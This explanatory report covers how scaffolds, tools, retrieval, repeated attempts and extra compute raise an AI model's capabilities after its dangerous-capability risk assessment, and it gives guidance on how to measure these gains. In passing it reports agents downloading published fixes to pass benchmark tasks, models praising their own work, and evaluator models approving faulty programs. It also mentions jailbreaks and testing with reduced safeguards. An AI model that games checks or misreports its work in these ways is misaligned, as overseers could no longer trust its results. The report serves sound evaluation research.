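# Capability gains from scaffolding and tools after an AI model's risk assessment

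## What a model's risk assessment measures and what can change after release

Around the time they release a new model, developers of advanced AI test it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They use the results in a model-level risk assessment, a judgement of the harm the model could cause. After the release, other people write software around the model, connect it to databases and programs, and pay for it to work longer on each problem. The model can then do more than its developer measured, without any further training.

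### A model alone and a model inside a scaffold

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Used alone, the model can draw only on the text it is given and what its weights retain from training. If someone asks it to find and book the cheapest flight from London to Lisbon on Friday, it can explain how to search and may give a plausible price, but it can't look up current fares or buy a ticket.

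The same model can also run inside a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Many engineers call this a "harness". A tool is anything outside the model that it can call. The tools here are a flight search, the user's calendar and a payment form. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the three tools. The model produces short text, in an agreed format, that names the flight search and gives the date. Ordinary code in the scaffold reads that text, runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. If the cheapest flight clashes with a meeting in the calendar, the model can try a later flight in the next round. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or spending.

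Engineers call the combination an agent. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, defines an agent as a system that uses tools, makes decisions in a loop and works out independently how to complete a task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. In its example of a flight booking, the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent reports in its last message.

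### The steps of an assessment

A risk assessment starts with a possible harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Assessors work with outside experts to determine how the harm might come about. For a biological attack by a novice, the experts may conclude that most novices lack hands-on laboratory skill.

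Assessors cannot carry out the harm, so they test the model on tasks that represent it. To test bench skill, for example, they might ask the model why a laboratory procedure has failed. Some ways of linking tasks to a harm take more work than others. Assessors can compare the new model's test scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe, which takes days. Testing for one missing skill, such as bench work, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Assessors can also have novices act out a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without, but the Forum doubts that this is feasible for every model.

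Next the assessors run the model in a set-up they choose, which includes the prompt, the tools, the scaffold and the number of tokens the model may use. (Tokens are the pieces of text used to measure how much work a model does, and run-time compute is the computation spent during that work.) Developers often test a version with reduced safeguards, because a refusal to answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for testing both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates what someone could do after getting round them, while testing with them checks whether they hold.

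The assessors then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. In the bench-skill example, the threshold might be the score of people with doctorates in virology. If a novice using the model scores well below that, the assessors infer that lack of skill is still a barrier for the novice. Finally, the developer decides on safeguards. Some developers have committed to a fixed set of measures once a model reaches the threshold, and others carry out a second assessment with the safeguards in place. Companies set out these commitments in their own safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds requirements for the tests.

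### The result belongs to the tested set-up

The steps of a risk assessment that follow the test run rely on a score, which depends on the set-up as well as the model's weights. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models in one simple scaffold on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They allowed each attempt 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. The scaffold could replace old text with a summary when the model's input grew too long, and the model could submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only acknowledged the submission.

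Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on all five benchmarks. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and a set of expert-knowledge questions, but less on other benchmarks. Feedback on whether an answer was right mattered most on the expert-knowledge questions and a set of software repair tasks. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are "protocol-dependent". Because they used only simple, general methods, they present their results as a lower bound on the performance such methods can draw out of models.

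The effect can be large enough to change how an assessor describes a model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models) reports how long a cybersecurity task, measured in a skilled human's working time, one recent model can complete with 80% success. That length rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. UK AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. Assessors can't assume that every score is too low, however, because on a benchmark of medical conversations every model levelled off within its usual budget.

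A model is more likely to solve a task if it gets more attempts. If it succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.8⁵). Which figure is relevant to the risk depends on whether the user has a verifier, a way to check whether a solution is right. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack on a server worked, but a novice following a laboratory procedure may have no such check.

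A later tester can tell whether capability has grown only if the first tester recorded the set-up, and recording practices are still inconsistent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of a draft guide by the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The table below combines STREAM's requirements with the settings that NAAIMES tells testers to log and the conditions that McFadyen and colleagues varied.

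| Part of the record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; whether it matches the released one; the provider that ran it |
| Safeguards | Those active during the test; attempts to get round them; how often the model refused |
| Prompts | The templates, and how the testers arrived at them |
| Scaffold | Name and code version, or a description; how it handles input that grows too long |
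| Tools and environment | Each tool, including any internet access; the closed-off computer in which the model acted |
| Run-time compute | Token ceiling, time limit and reasoning-effort setting |
| Sampling | Temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of text) and similar settings |
| Attempts and feedback | Attempts per task; whether the model learned if an answer was right |
| Scoring | Method of grading; how the score combines several attempts |
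| Result | Mean or best score, number of runs, range of uncertainty |
| Alternative conditions | Scores with other tools, scaffolds or safeguards, or a statement that the testers tried none |
| Logs | Complete inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment |

Two of these rows, the token ceiling and the provider, deserve more care than they tend to get. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the token ceiling only from reports that seek full credit, so a report can meet their minimum and still omit a number that can change the result a lot. The provider matters because, as NAAIMES warns, different companies can run nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance by allowing it shorter inputs.

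The row on alternative conditions is the most useful one for judging what a better scaffold would do. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with that scaffolding, a larger resource limit and the best of five attempts. A reader who saw only the first score could not tell how much the result depends on effort. The standard lets a developer withhold such details from the public if they could help an attacker, and show them to an independent third party instead.

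### What can change after release

A downstream developer is anyone other than the model's maker who builds a product or agent on the model. Downstream developers can write a better scaffold, add tools, or use more run-time compute. A common addition is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's input. The model's weights stay the same as when it was assessed.

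Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a specialised set of examples, changes the weights. Developers also release new versions of the weights, called checkpoints, sometimes under the same product name. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that developers can update models after release, and that for some older models AISI tested later checkpoints than the original. If a model scores higher a year later and nobody recorded the version, the improvement could have come from the scaffold or from the weights.

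A developer can test a new checkpoint before releasing it. But someone outside the company can release a new scaffold at any time, without any change to the model that would prompt a new risk assessment.

Some cases are hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessments usually cover one model at a time and can miss a pair whose strengths complement each other. When one model calls another, the second counts as a tool and the first model's weights stay the same. But if the second is newer and stronger, it would be odd to credit the gain to the older one. A jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, also leaves the weights unchanged, but it unlocks capability that a test without safeguards should already have found.

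### Elicitation headroom

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. Elicitation headroom is the gap between the capability an assessment measured and what users later achieve with the same weights, so it excludes improvements from fine-tuning or a new checkpoint.

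Suppose an assessment finds that a model completes 20% of a set of tasks. Had the testers used the best methods known at the time, it would have completed 35%. Two years later, users with new scaffolds and tools reach 50%. The headroom is the 30 percentage points between 20% and 50%. The first 15 points are testing shortfall, which methods already known at release would have revealed. The other 15 are later gain, which comes from scaffolds, tools or spending that appear after release.

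UK AISI says in its trends report that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it does not maximise run-time compute and does not always build scaffolds specially for the test. More time, money and skill would reduce this kind of testing shortfall. Later gain is harder to address, because assessors cannot test a model at release with software that nobody has written yet. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released in the future. Assessors can forecast the later gain, put a bound on it, or watch for it once the model is in use.

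The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A result that takes 50 million tokens counts as shortfall if the testers could have bought that many at release but did not, and as later gain if users can afford them only because prices have since fallen. The split also depends on which users the assessor has in mind, because a well-funded group and a lone amateur will get different performance from the same model. The measured score can also be too high, which hides part of the headroom. Testers may have tuned their prompts on the same questions they report results for, or the model may have found the answers online.

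### Percentage points and log-odds

A rise from 20% to 50% can be described as 30 percentage points or as 150 percent, and writers do not always make clear which they mean. For instance, UK AISI writes that increasing the token budget tenfold raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, which could be read either way.

Percentage points are easy to understand but awkward for comparing gains at different starting levels, since a model that already scores 90% has only 10 points left to win. Log-odds avoid that ceiling. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

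log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 20% the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and the log-odds are −1.39. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Going from 20% to 50% therefore adds 1.39 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by four. The same gain takes a model from 1% to about 3.9%, or from 80% to about 94%. In the headroom example, the testing shortfall and the later gain were equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the shortfall is 0.77 and the gain is 0.62.

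A given scaffold may not add the same log-odds at every starting level, so this needs to be measured. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of 0%, because zero has no logarithm, and for scores of 100%. Tests of dangerous capabilities can produce scores of 0%. If a model has no successes in 20 independent attempts, an assessor can conclude only that its true success rate is probably below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

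## How scaffolds and tools improve a model whose weights do not change

Each part of a scaffold fills a different gap in what a model can do alone. For example, search supplies facts the model never learned, and running the model in a loop lets it find out that one step has failed before it writes the next. An assessor who knows what each part adds can judge which low scores are likely to rise.

### Acting and observing

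The simplest scaffold is little more than the loop from the flight-booking example, in which the model sees the result of each action before it produces the next. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) added a place for the model to write some reasoning before it acts. They gave Google's PaLM-540B three actions for answering questions from Wikipedia: read the opening of an article, find a phrase in it, and submit an answer. A few worked examples in the prompt showed the format.

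The loop of reasoning and acting gave the model access to facts. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the model's failures when it reasoned without acting, and none when it used the loop. But other reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The loop did better than plain reasoning on a fact-checking benchmark (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that require information from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%).

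*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the claim that writing out reasoning between actions improves planning. It attributes ReAct's success in a simulated household to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, and finds that changes as small as a synonym in the examples could upset the results. Even if the paper is right, a model can use a search result only if something runs the search.

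The loop can be very short. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, most of them for programming. The smallest has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. On a standard software-repair benchmark, its developers report scores in the same range as scaffolds a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates.

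### Exact work in code

Language models make mistakes in long calculations even when they have set up the problem correctly. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) replaced one number in each of a set of school mathematics problems with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 23.1% of these problems by written reasoning and 61.2% when it wrote a Python program that an interpreter ran. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues inspected, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so most of the failures were in the arithmetic.

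Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two arguments that a code interpreter widens the range of problems a model can solve. One uses an idealised hash function, a procedure whose output looks random. If a solution needs an m-bit output from this function, a model that can't run it has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The other argument is about the number of tokens needed. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in prose takes many millions, so under any realistic token limit a model can use some methods only through code.

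An interpreter will run a program even if the program is wrong, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't help with a problem the model has misunderstood. Gains therefore depend on the kind of problem. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found very little improvement in geometry, where gains were the smallest among four types of mathematics problem.

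### Facts from outside the weights

Search and retrieval supply facts that training left out or that the model recalls unreliably. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on exam questions in 57 subjects. It answered 42.3% correctly without retrieval and 98.6% with it. The second figure is an upper bound, because they had built the document collection from the exam questions and their answers. When they replaced the correct answers in the documents with plausible wrong ones, accuracy fell to 27%, well below the score without retrieval.

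Retrieved documents can make a model less accurate even when they are true. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model was about six percentage points less accurate with retrieved passages than without them. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and when these were true but off topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. An assessor who tests a model with a poor search tool may therefore underestimate what the model can do with no tool.

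### Limited context, notes and skill documents

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every action and result in the loop adds to that text, so the scaffold needs a way to choose what to keep, as Anthropic notes in its guidance on the subject. In a 2026 account of scaffolds for long programming jobs, Anthropic reports that models lose coherence as the window fills, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early as it approached the limit.

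Models can also make more errors when the record of earlier turns contains mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Removing the earlier turns from the input reduced the effect. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show it.

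Scaffolds deal with a crowded context window in two main ways. Compaction replaces older text with a summary and lets the same run continue. A reset starts again with an empty window and a handover note on the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic found that resets were enough for Sonnet 4.5 but compaction alone was not. Both methods discard text that may matter later, so the scaffold in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a complete log outside the window, from which the model can fetch earlier events.

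Written instructions can give a model know-how, just as retrieval gives it facts. A skill document describes how to do one kind of task, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* explains that the model opens the full text only when a task needs it. Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven scaffolds they studied support a common skill format. A specialist who can't program can write a skill document, and anyone can then copy it.

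### Plans, sub-agents and checks

METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, uses both a ReAct scaffold and a more elaborate one called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. Each of these roles is a call to a language model with different instructions. This lets the agent consider several options before doing anything it can't undo.

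Anthropic's scaffold for building applications divides the work among three components. A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator operates the finished program as a user would and reports faults. Without the planner, the generator attempted too little. The separate evaluator was necessary because models tend to praise their own work. The evaluator also needed tuning, because early versions found real faults and then approved the program anyway.

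Sub-agents, which are separate model calls that each handle one part of a task, also save space in the main agent's context window. Each starts with an empty window and returns only its result, so the main agent never has to hold the intermediate text.

### How small gains per step add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 independently of the others, and any error makes the whole task fail. The task then succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Adding a check that repairs four in five errors would raise the success rate of each step by four percentage points, to 99%, and that of the whole task by 46 points, to 82% (0.99²⁰).

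The same assumptions give the length of task that a model can complete with a chosen probability s. Sinha and colleagues write it as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the chance of success per step. For an even chance of finishing, H is about 14 steps at 95% per step and 69 steps at 99%.

Real tasks break these assumptions. Success falls faster than the formula predicts if earlier errors in the input cause new ones, and more slowly if the agent can notice and undo its mistakes. A check can also turn correct steps into errors. If the check above does this to one correct step in a hundred while repairing four errors in five, each step succeeds 98.05% of the time and the 20-step task succeeds only 67% of the time.

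A scaffold can check a model's answers by taking a vote among them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Their version had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the scaffold made fresh calls to the model and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and collected the rest until one answer led every other by three votes. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

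If the right answer competes with a single wrong one and the votes are independent, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.95 and k at 3, this is 99.985%. Voting in this way would raise the 20-step task from 36% to 99.7%.

The method needs steps so small that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. It also works less well when votes share an error. For example, one move in the puzzle took 18 rounds to settle. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the experiment shows reliable execution but provides little evidence about devising a plan. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when each answer covered many steps, probably because independent answers seldom agree on a long chain of steps, so a vote can't correct errors within it.

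### Several attempts at the same task

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, 20 independent attempts all fail 36% of the time. At least one succeeds the other 64% of the time, and a reliable verifier will pick it out. Testers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. For a task with a known chance p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown. Testers make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate

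pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in 12 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or 68%. (Putting the observed rate of 2/12 into the simpler formula gives 60%. On average that method comes out too low.) Testers then take the mean over all tasks.

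A model's average success rate does not determine how much repeated attempts will add. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a set, 20 independent attempts per task will solve about 64% of the tasks. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 20 attempts will still solve only 5%. Attempts can also fail together because they start from the same mistaken plan, or because the sampling settings allow so little randomness that the attempts are nearly identical.

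Most of the gain from repeated attempts is lost without a verifier that can identify correct answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But when one answer had to be chosen for each problem, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, using the better of the two usual methods, a majority vote or a model that scores answers.

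An unreliable verifier limits how much repeated attempts can improve the success rate. For example, the model with a 5% chance of success per attempt could be paired with a verifier that accepts every right solution but also one in 20 wrong ones. Only 51% of accepted solutions would be right, so a user who takes the first one can't do better than 51% with any number of attempts. Twenty attempts give a 45% success rate, compared with 64% with a perfect verifier.

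Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming tasks, where the verifier was a set of tests that missed some faults. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. With a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the computation used, and sometimes it was zero. The study used models from 2024, but the ceiling also applies to newer models because it comes from the verifier's errors. The ceiling doesn't apply when the verifier is a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, because such a program doesn't accept wrong proofs.

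### Tasks that allow a fresh start

An agent can make repeated attempts at a task only if it can return to the starting point. An attacker who has a copy of a program on their own computer can try to break it a thousand times, each time from the same state. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords does not allow this. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, call the first kind of task non-stateful and the second stateful. In their model of an attack, a stateful task permits only one attempt, so pass@k becomes pass@1. The agent can still take more actions within that attempt, but it can't undo an early mistake. The same limit applies to a laboratory procedure that uses up scarce material.

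Wei and colleagues point out that even when an attacker can make only one real attempt, they can first study the target, build a copy of it and improve the agent on the copy. An assessor should therefore ask whether someone could rehearse the task, as well as whether they could repeat it.

### How a scaffold can make a model worse

Each part of a scaffold is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that assumption may be wrong for a particular model. Anthropic added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks early. When its engineers ran the same scaffold with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and the resets were "dead weight".

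METR saw other mismatches when it ran two models in commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs it used most of its limited queries on a script that never printed the results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help even though there was no user, perhaps because people mostly use Codex interactively. Preliminary METR results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe.

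A mistake in a plan affects every later step, so Anthropic told its planner to leave out technical detail. Summaries can also cause mistakes when they omit a fact that the agent needs later. More elaborate instructions may not help. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which software improved a scaffold automatically. The gains came from the scaffold's tools, its long-term memory and the code that connects them to the model, while the new system prompt alone did not help.

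### Training a model inside a scaffold

The division between model and scaffold is clear only if they were developed separately. Yao and colleagues provide an early example of training a model to use a scaffold. With prompting alone, their ReAct method was the worst of four for two smaller PaLM models. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs for each method, ReAct was the best. The smallest model, fine-tuned on ReAct runs, outperformed a model nearly eight times its size under every prompting method.

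Developers now deliberately fit models and scaffolds to each other. METR notes that companies have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, would do much better in Codex than GPT-5 itself. Barbaste and colleagues describe a model that its developers trained together with the software-repair process it runs in. Training can also replace a scaffold, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where reasoning models no longer needed one to remove their old errors.

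As a result, assessors cannot assume that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model's score. Suppose a new model scores 30% in a general scaffold and 50% in the one it was trained in, while an older model scores 30% in both. The second scaffold adds 20 percentage points to the new model's score and nothing to the older model's. If the new model's developer tests it only in the general scaffold, the missing 20 points are testing shortfall, because the better scaffold already existed at release. If a downstream developer trains the model further inside their own scaffold, the gain falls outside elicitation headroom, although it can enable just as much harm.

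### Where to suspect large headroom

An assessor should suspect that a score understates what later users will achieve if the task has any of these features:

- Success is easy to verify and each attempt can start afresh, as in the search for a flaw in software that the user has a copy of. Even a low success rate per attempt can then become a high one.
- The task is a long chain of steps that the model usually gets right, and the test scaffold did not check them. Small improvements per step multiply.
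- It involves exact calculation or a search through many cases, and the model had no code interpreter.
- It depends on facts or procedures that exist in writing, or that a specialist could write down, and the model had no good way to find them.
- The logs show the agent repeating itself, losing earlier information or stopping early. Changes to the scaffold can fix all three.

Scaffolds and tools are likely to improve performance less when a task allows only one try, gives no sign of success until it is too late, and depends on judgement that nobody has written down. A realistic practice version of the task would remove the first two obstacles.

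## Measuring how much a scaffold adds

To measure directly how much a scaffold adds, researchers run the same model in two scaffolds on the same tasks and compare the scores. Published comparisons range from no measurable difference to gains of about 60 percentage points. Most of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared, and some comes from flaws in the comparisons.

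### Keeping everything else equal

Both runs must use the same weights. To ensure this, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used software to check the model's identity before each batch of runs. The two scaffolds should also offer the same tools, unless the tester wants to know what the tools add. If one scaffold has a web browser and the other only a search function, the result measures the effect of the browser as well as that of the scaffold's loop.

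An equal budget is harder to define, because scaffolds differ in how fast they use tokens, time and money. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. With Claude Opus 4.8, the limit cut off 32 of 160 runs in one scaffold and one in the other. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct solution, so counting every cut-off run as a failure would have lowered that scaffold's score by about seven percentage points.

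METR limited Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens per task, and the model's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. To check whether the limit was high enough, METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed.

### Enough tasks and enough runs

Comparing two scaffolds task by task removes much of the noise, because only tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from scratch, GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 17 tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 12 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. It completed four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If a coin toss had decided each of these five tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time, so the three-task lead is weak evidence that Codex is better.

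A rough formula gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 8d / δ²

Here d is the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree, and δ is the difference in success rates. If the runs disagree on 13% of tasks, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 420 tasks, and detecting 10 points takes about 100. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculated similar figures for their own test sets. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, they would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

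Results also vary between runs of the same setup. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one agent on a software-repair benchmark differed by up to 6 points. They therefore reran the same model in the same scaffold and used the change in results as a baseline. On their 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

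A single run can produce a convincing but false result. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 tasks in each of three scaffolds. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one scaffold scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Faults, leaks and tuning

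A low score may come from a technical fault rather than a weak scaffold. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

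An agent with internet access can look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' access to everything except the model.

Developers often improve a scaffold by studying its failures on a benchmark, and the gain may not carry over to other tasks. A fair comparison therefore needs tasks that nobody used for tuning. Arjmandi took some from four private code collections and others from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. The choice of 80 tasks from this pool of 256 still affected the result. The 80 included every task on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agents had disagreed in a trial run. Such tasks made up 30% of the 80 but only 9% of the 256, so the average result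 may not apply to ordinary work.

### An early experiment with GPT-4

In 2024 METR compared how much a developer's training and an outsider's scaffold each improved GPT-4. It tested the model on 195 moderately easy tasks that it had not used to develop its agents. In a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5%. The June 2023 release, after OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), succeeded on 30%. That increase came from new weights, so it is not elicitation headroom.

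METR then kept using the June release and improved the scaffold by adding tools, adjusting the prompts, and having a fine-tuned copy of the model choose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

METR said these figures could be too high because it had chosen tasks partly for being likely to show differences between agents. It said they could also be too low, because it had left out many obvious techniques and because tasks closer to dangerous uses, which OpenAI had optimised less for, might leave more room for improvement. Models and scaffolds have both changed a great deal since the experiment, so it is useful mainly for separating the two sources of improvement.

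### Comparisons that found large gains

The largest gains come from tasks the model could hardly attempt before. For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. They ran six models in OpenClaw, a general scaffold, and measured success on 20 tasks. They then added skill documents, which explained the commands for each service, and a prompt with ten general rules for working across services.

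The models succeeded in 0% to 8% of attempts without these additions and in 39% to 63% with them. Li and colleagues call the low starting point an "information floor" because the models lacked information about which commands existed. Between 39% and 65% of the runs without the additions ended within three steps. Li and colleagues also warn that they refined the documents and rules on the tasks used to measure the gains, so the gains are an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere. The experiment shows assessors that a model can score near zero simply because nobody told it how to use its tools.

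In one of the best-known scaffold effects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, compared with 42% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents by accuracy and cost, had tested the model in CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team that the model did far better in Claude Code, and the team confirmed the higher score. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists a cost of $87 for that run, and its page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for the run in CORE-Agent.

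The team also found grading errors in the benchmark. Correcting them raised Claude Code's score to 95%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later repaired the benchmark more thoroughly and tested newer models. The table shows both sets of results. The "developer's scaffold" is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Version of CORE-Bench | Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold | Change in log-odds |
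|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +0.56 |
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −0.36 |
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +0.72 |
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +1.57 |
| Corrected, 39 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | +0.65 |
| Corrected, 39 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% | Undefined |
| Corrected, 39 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% | +2.87 |

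On the corrected benchmark, the gap for Opus 4.5 is only 8 points. The tasks and grading changed, and the model's reasoning setting differed between the two scaffolds, so the drop from 36 points can't be attributed to one cause. But the original figure is a poor estimate of what Claude Code adds in general.

The reverse result for Opus 4.1 is also fragile. It depends on four tasks, and the leaderboard lists another CORE-Agent run of the same model with more reasoning at 42%, the same as its score in Claude Code.

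The 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 is better evidence, because the model had the same reasoning setting in both scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues traced part of CORE-Agent's weakness to GPT-5.4 reading figures as images, which it did in 56% of its runs there and only 1% in Codex. Agents that read an image after giving up on the original code were right only about half the time. An assessor who had used only CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4, even though the scaffold was made for the benchmark and worked perfectly with Opus 4.6.

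*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches and file reading. Starace set out the hypotheses and methods in advance. Each model had three attempts at each question in each scaffold. The largest gap between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

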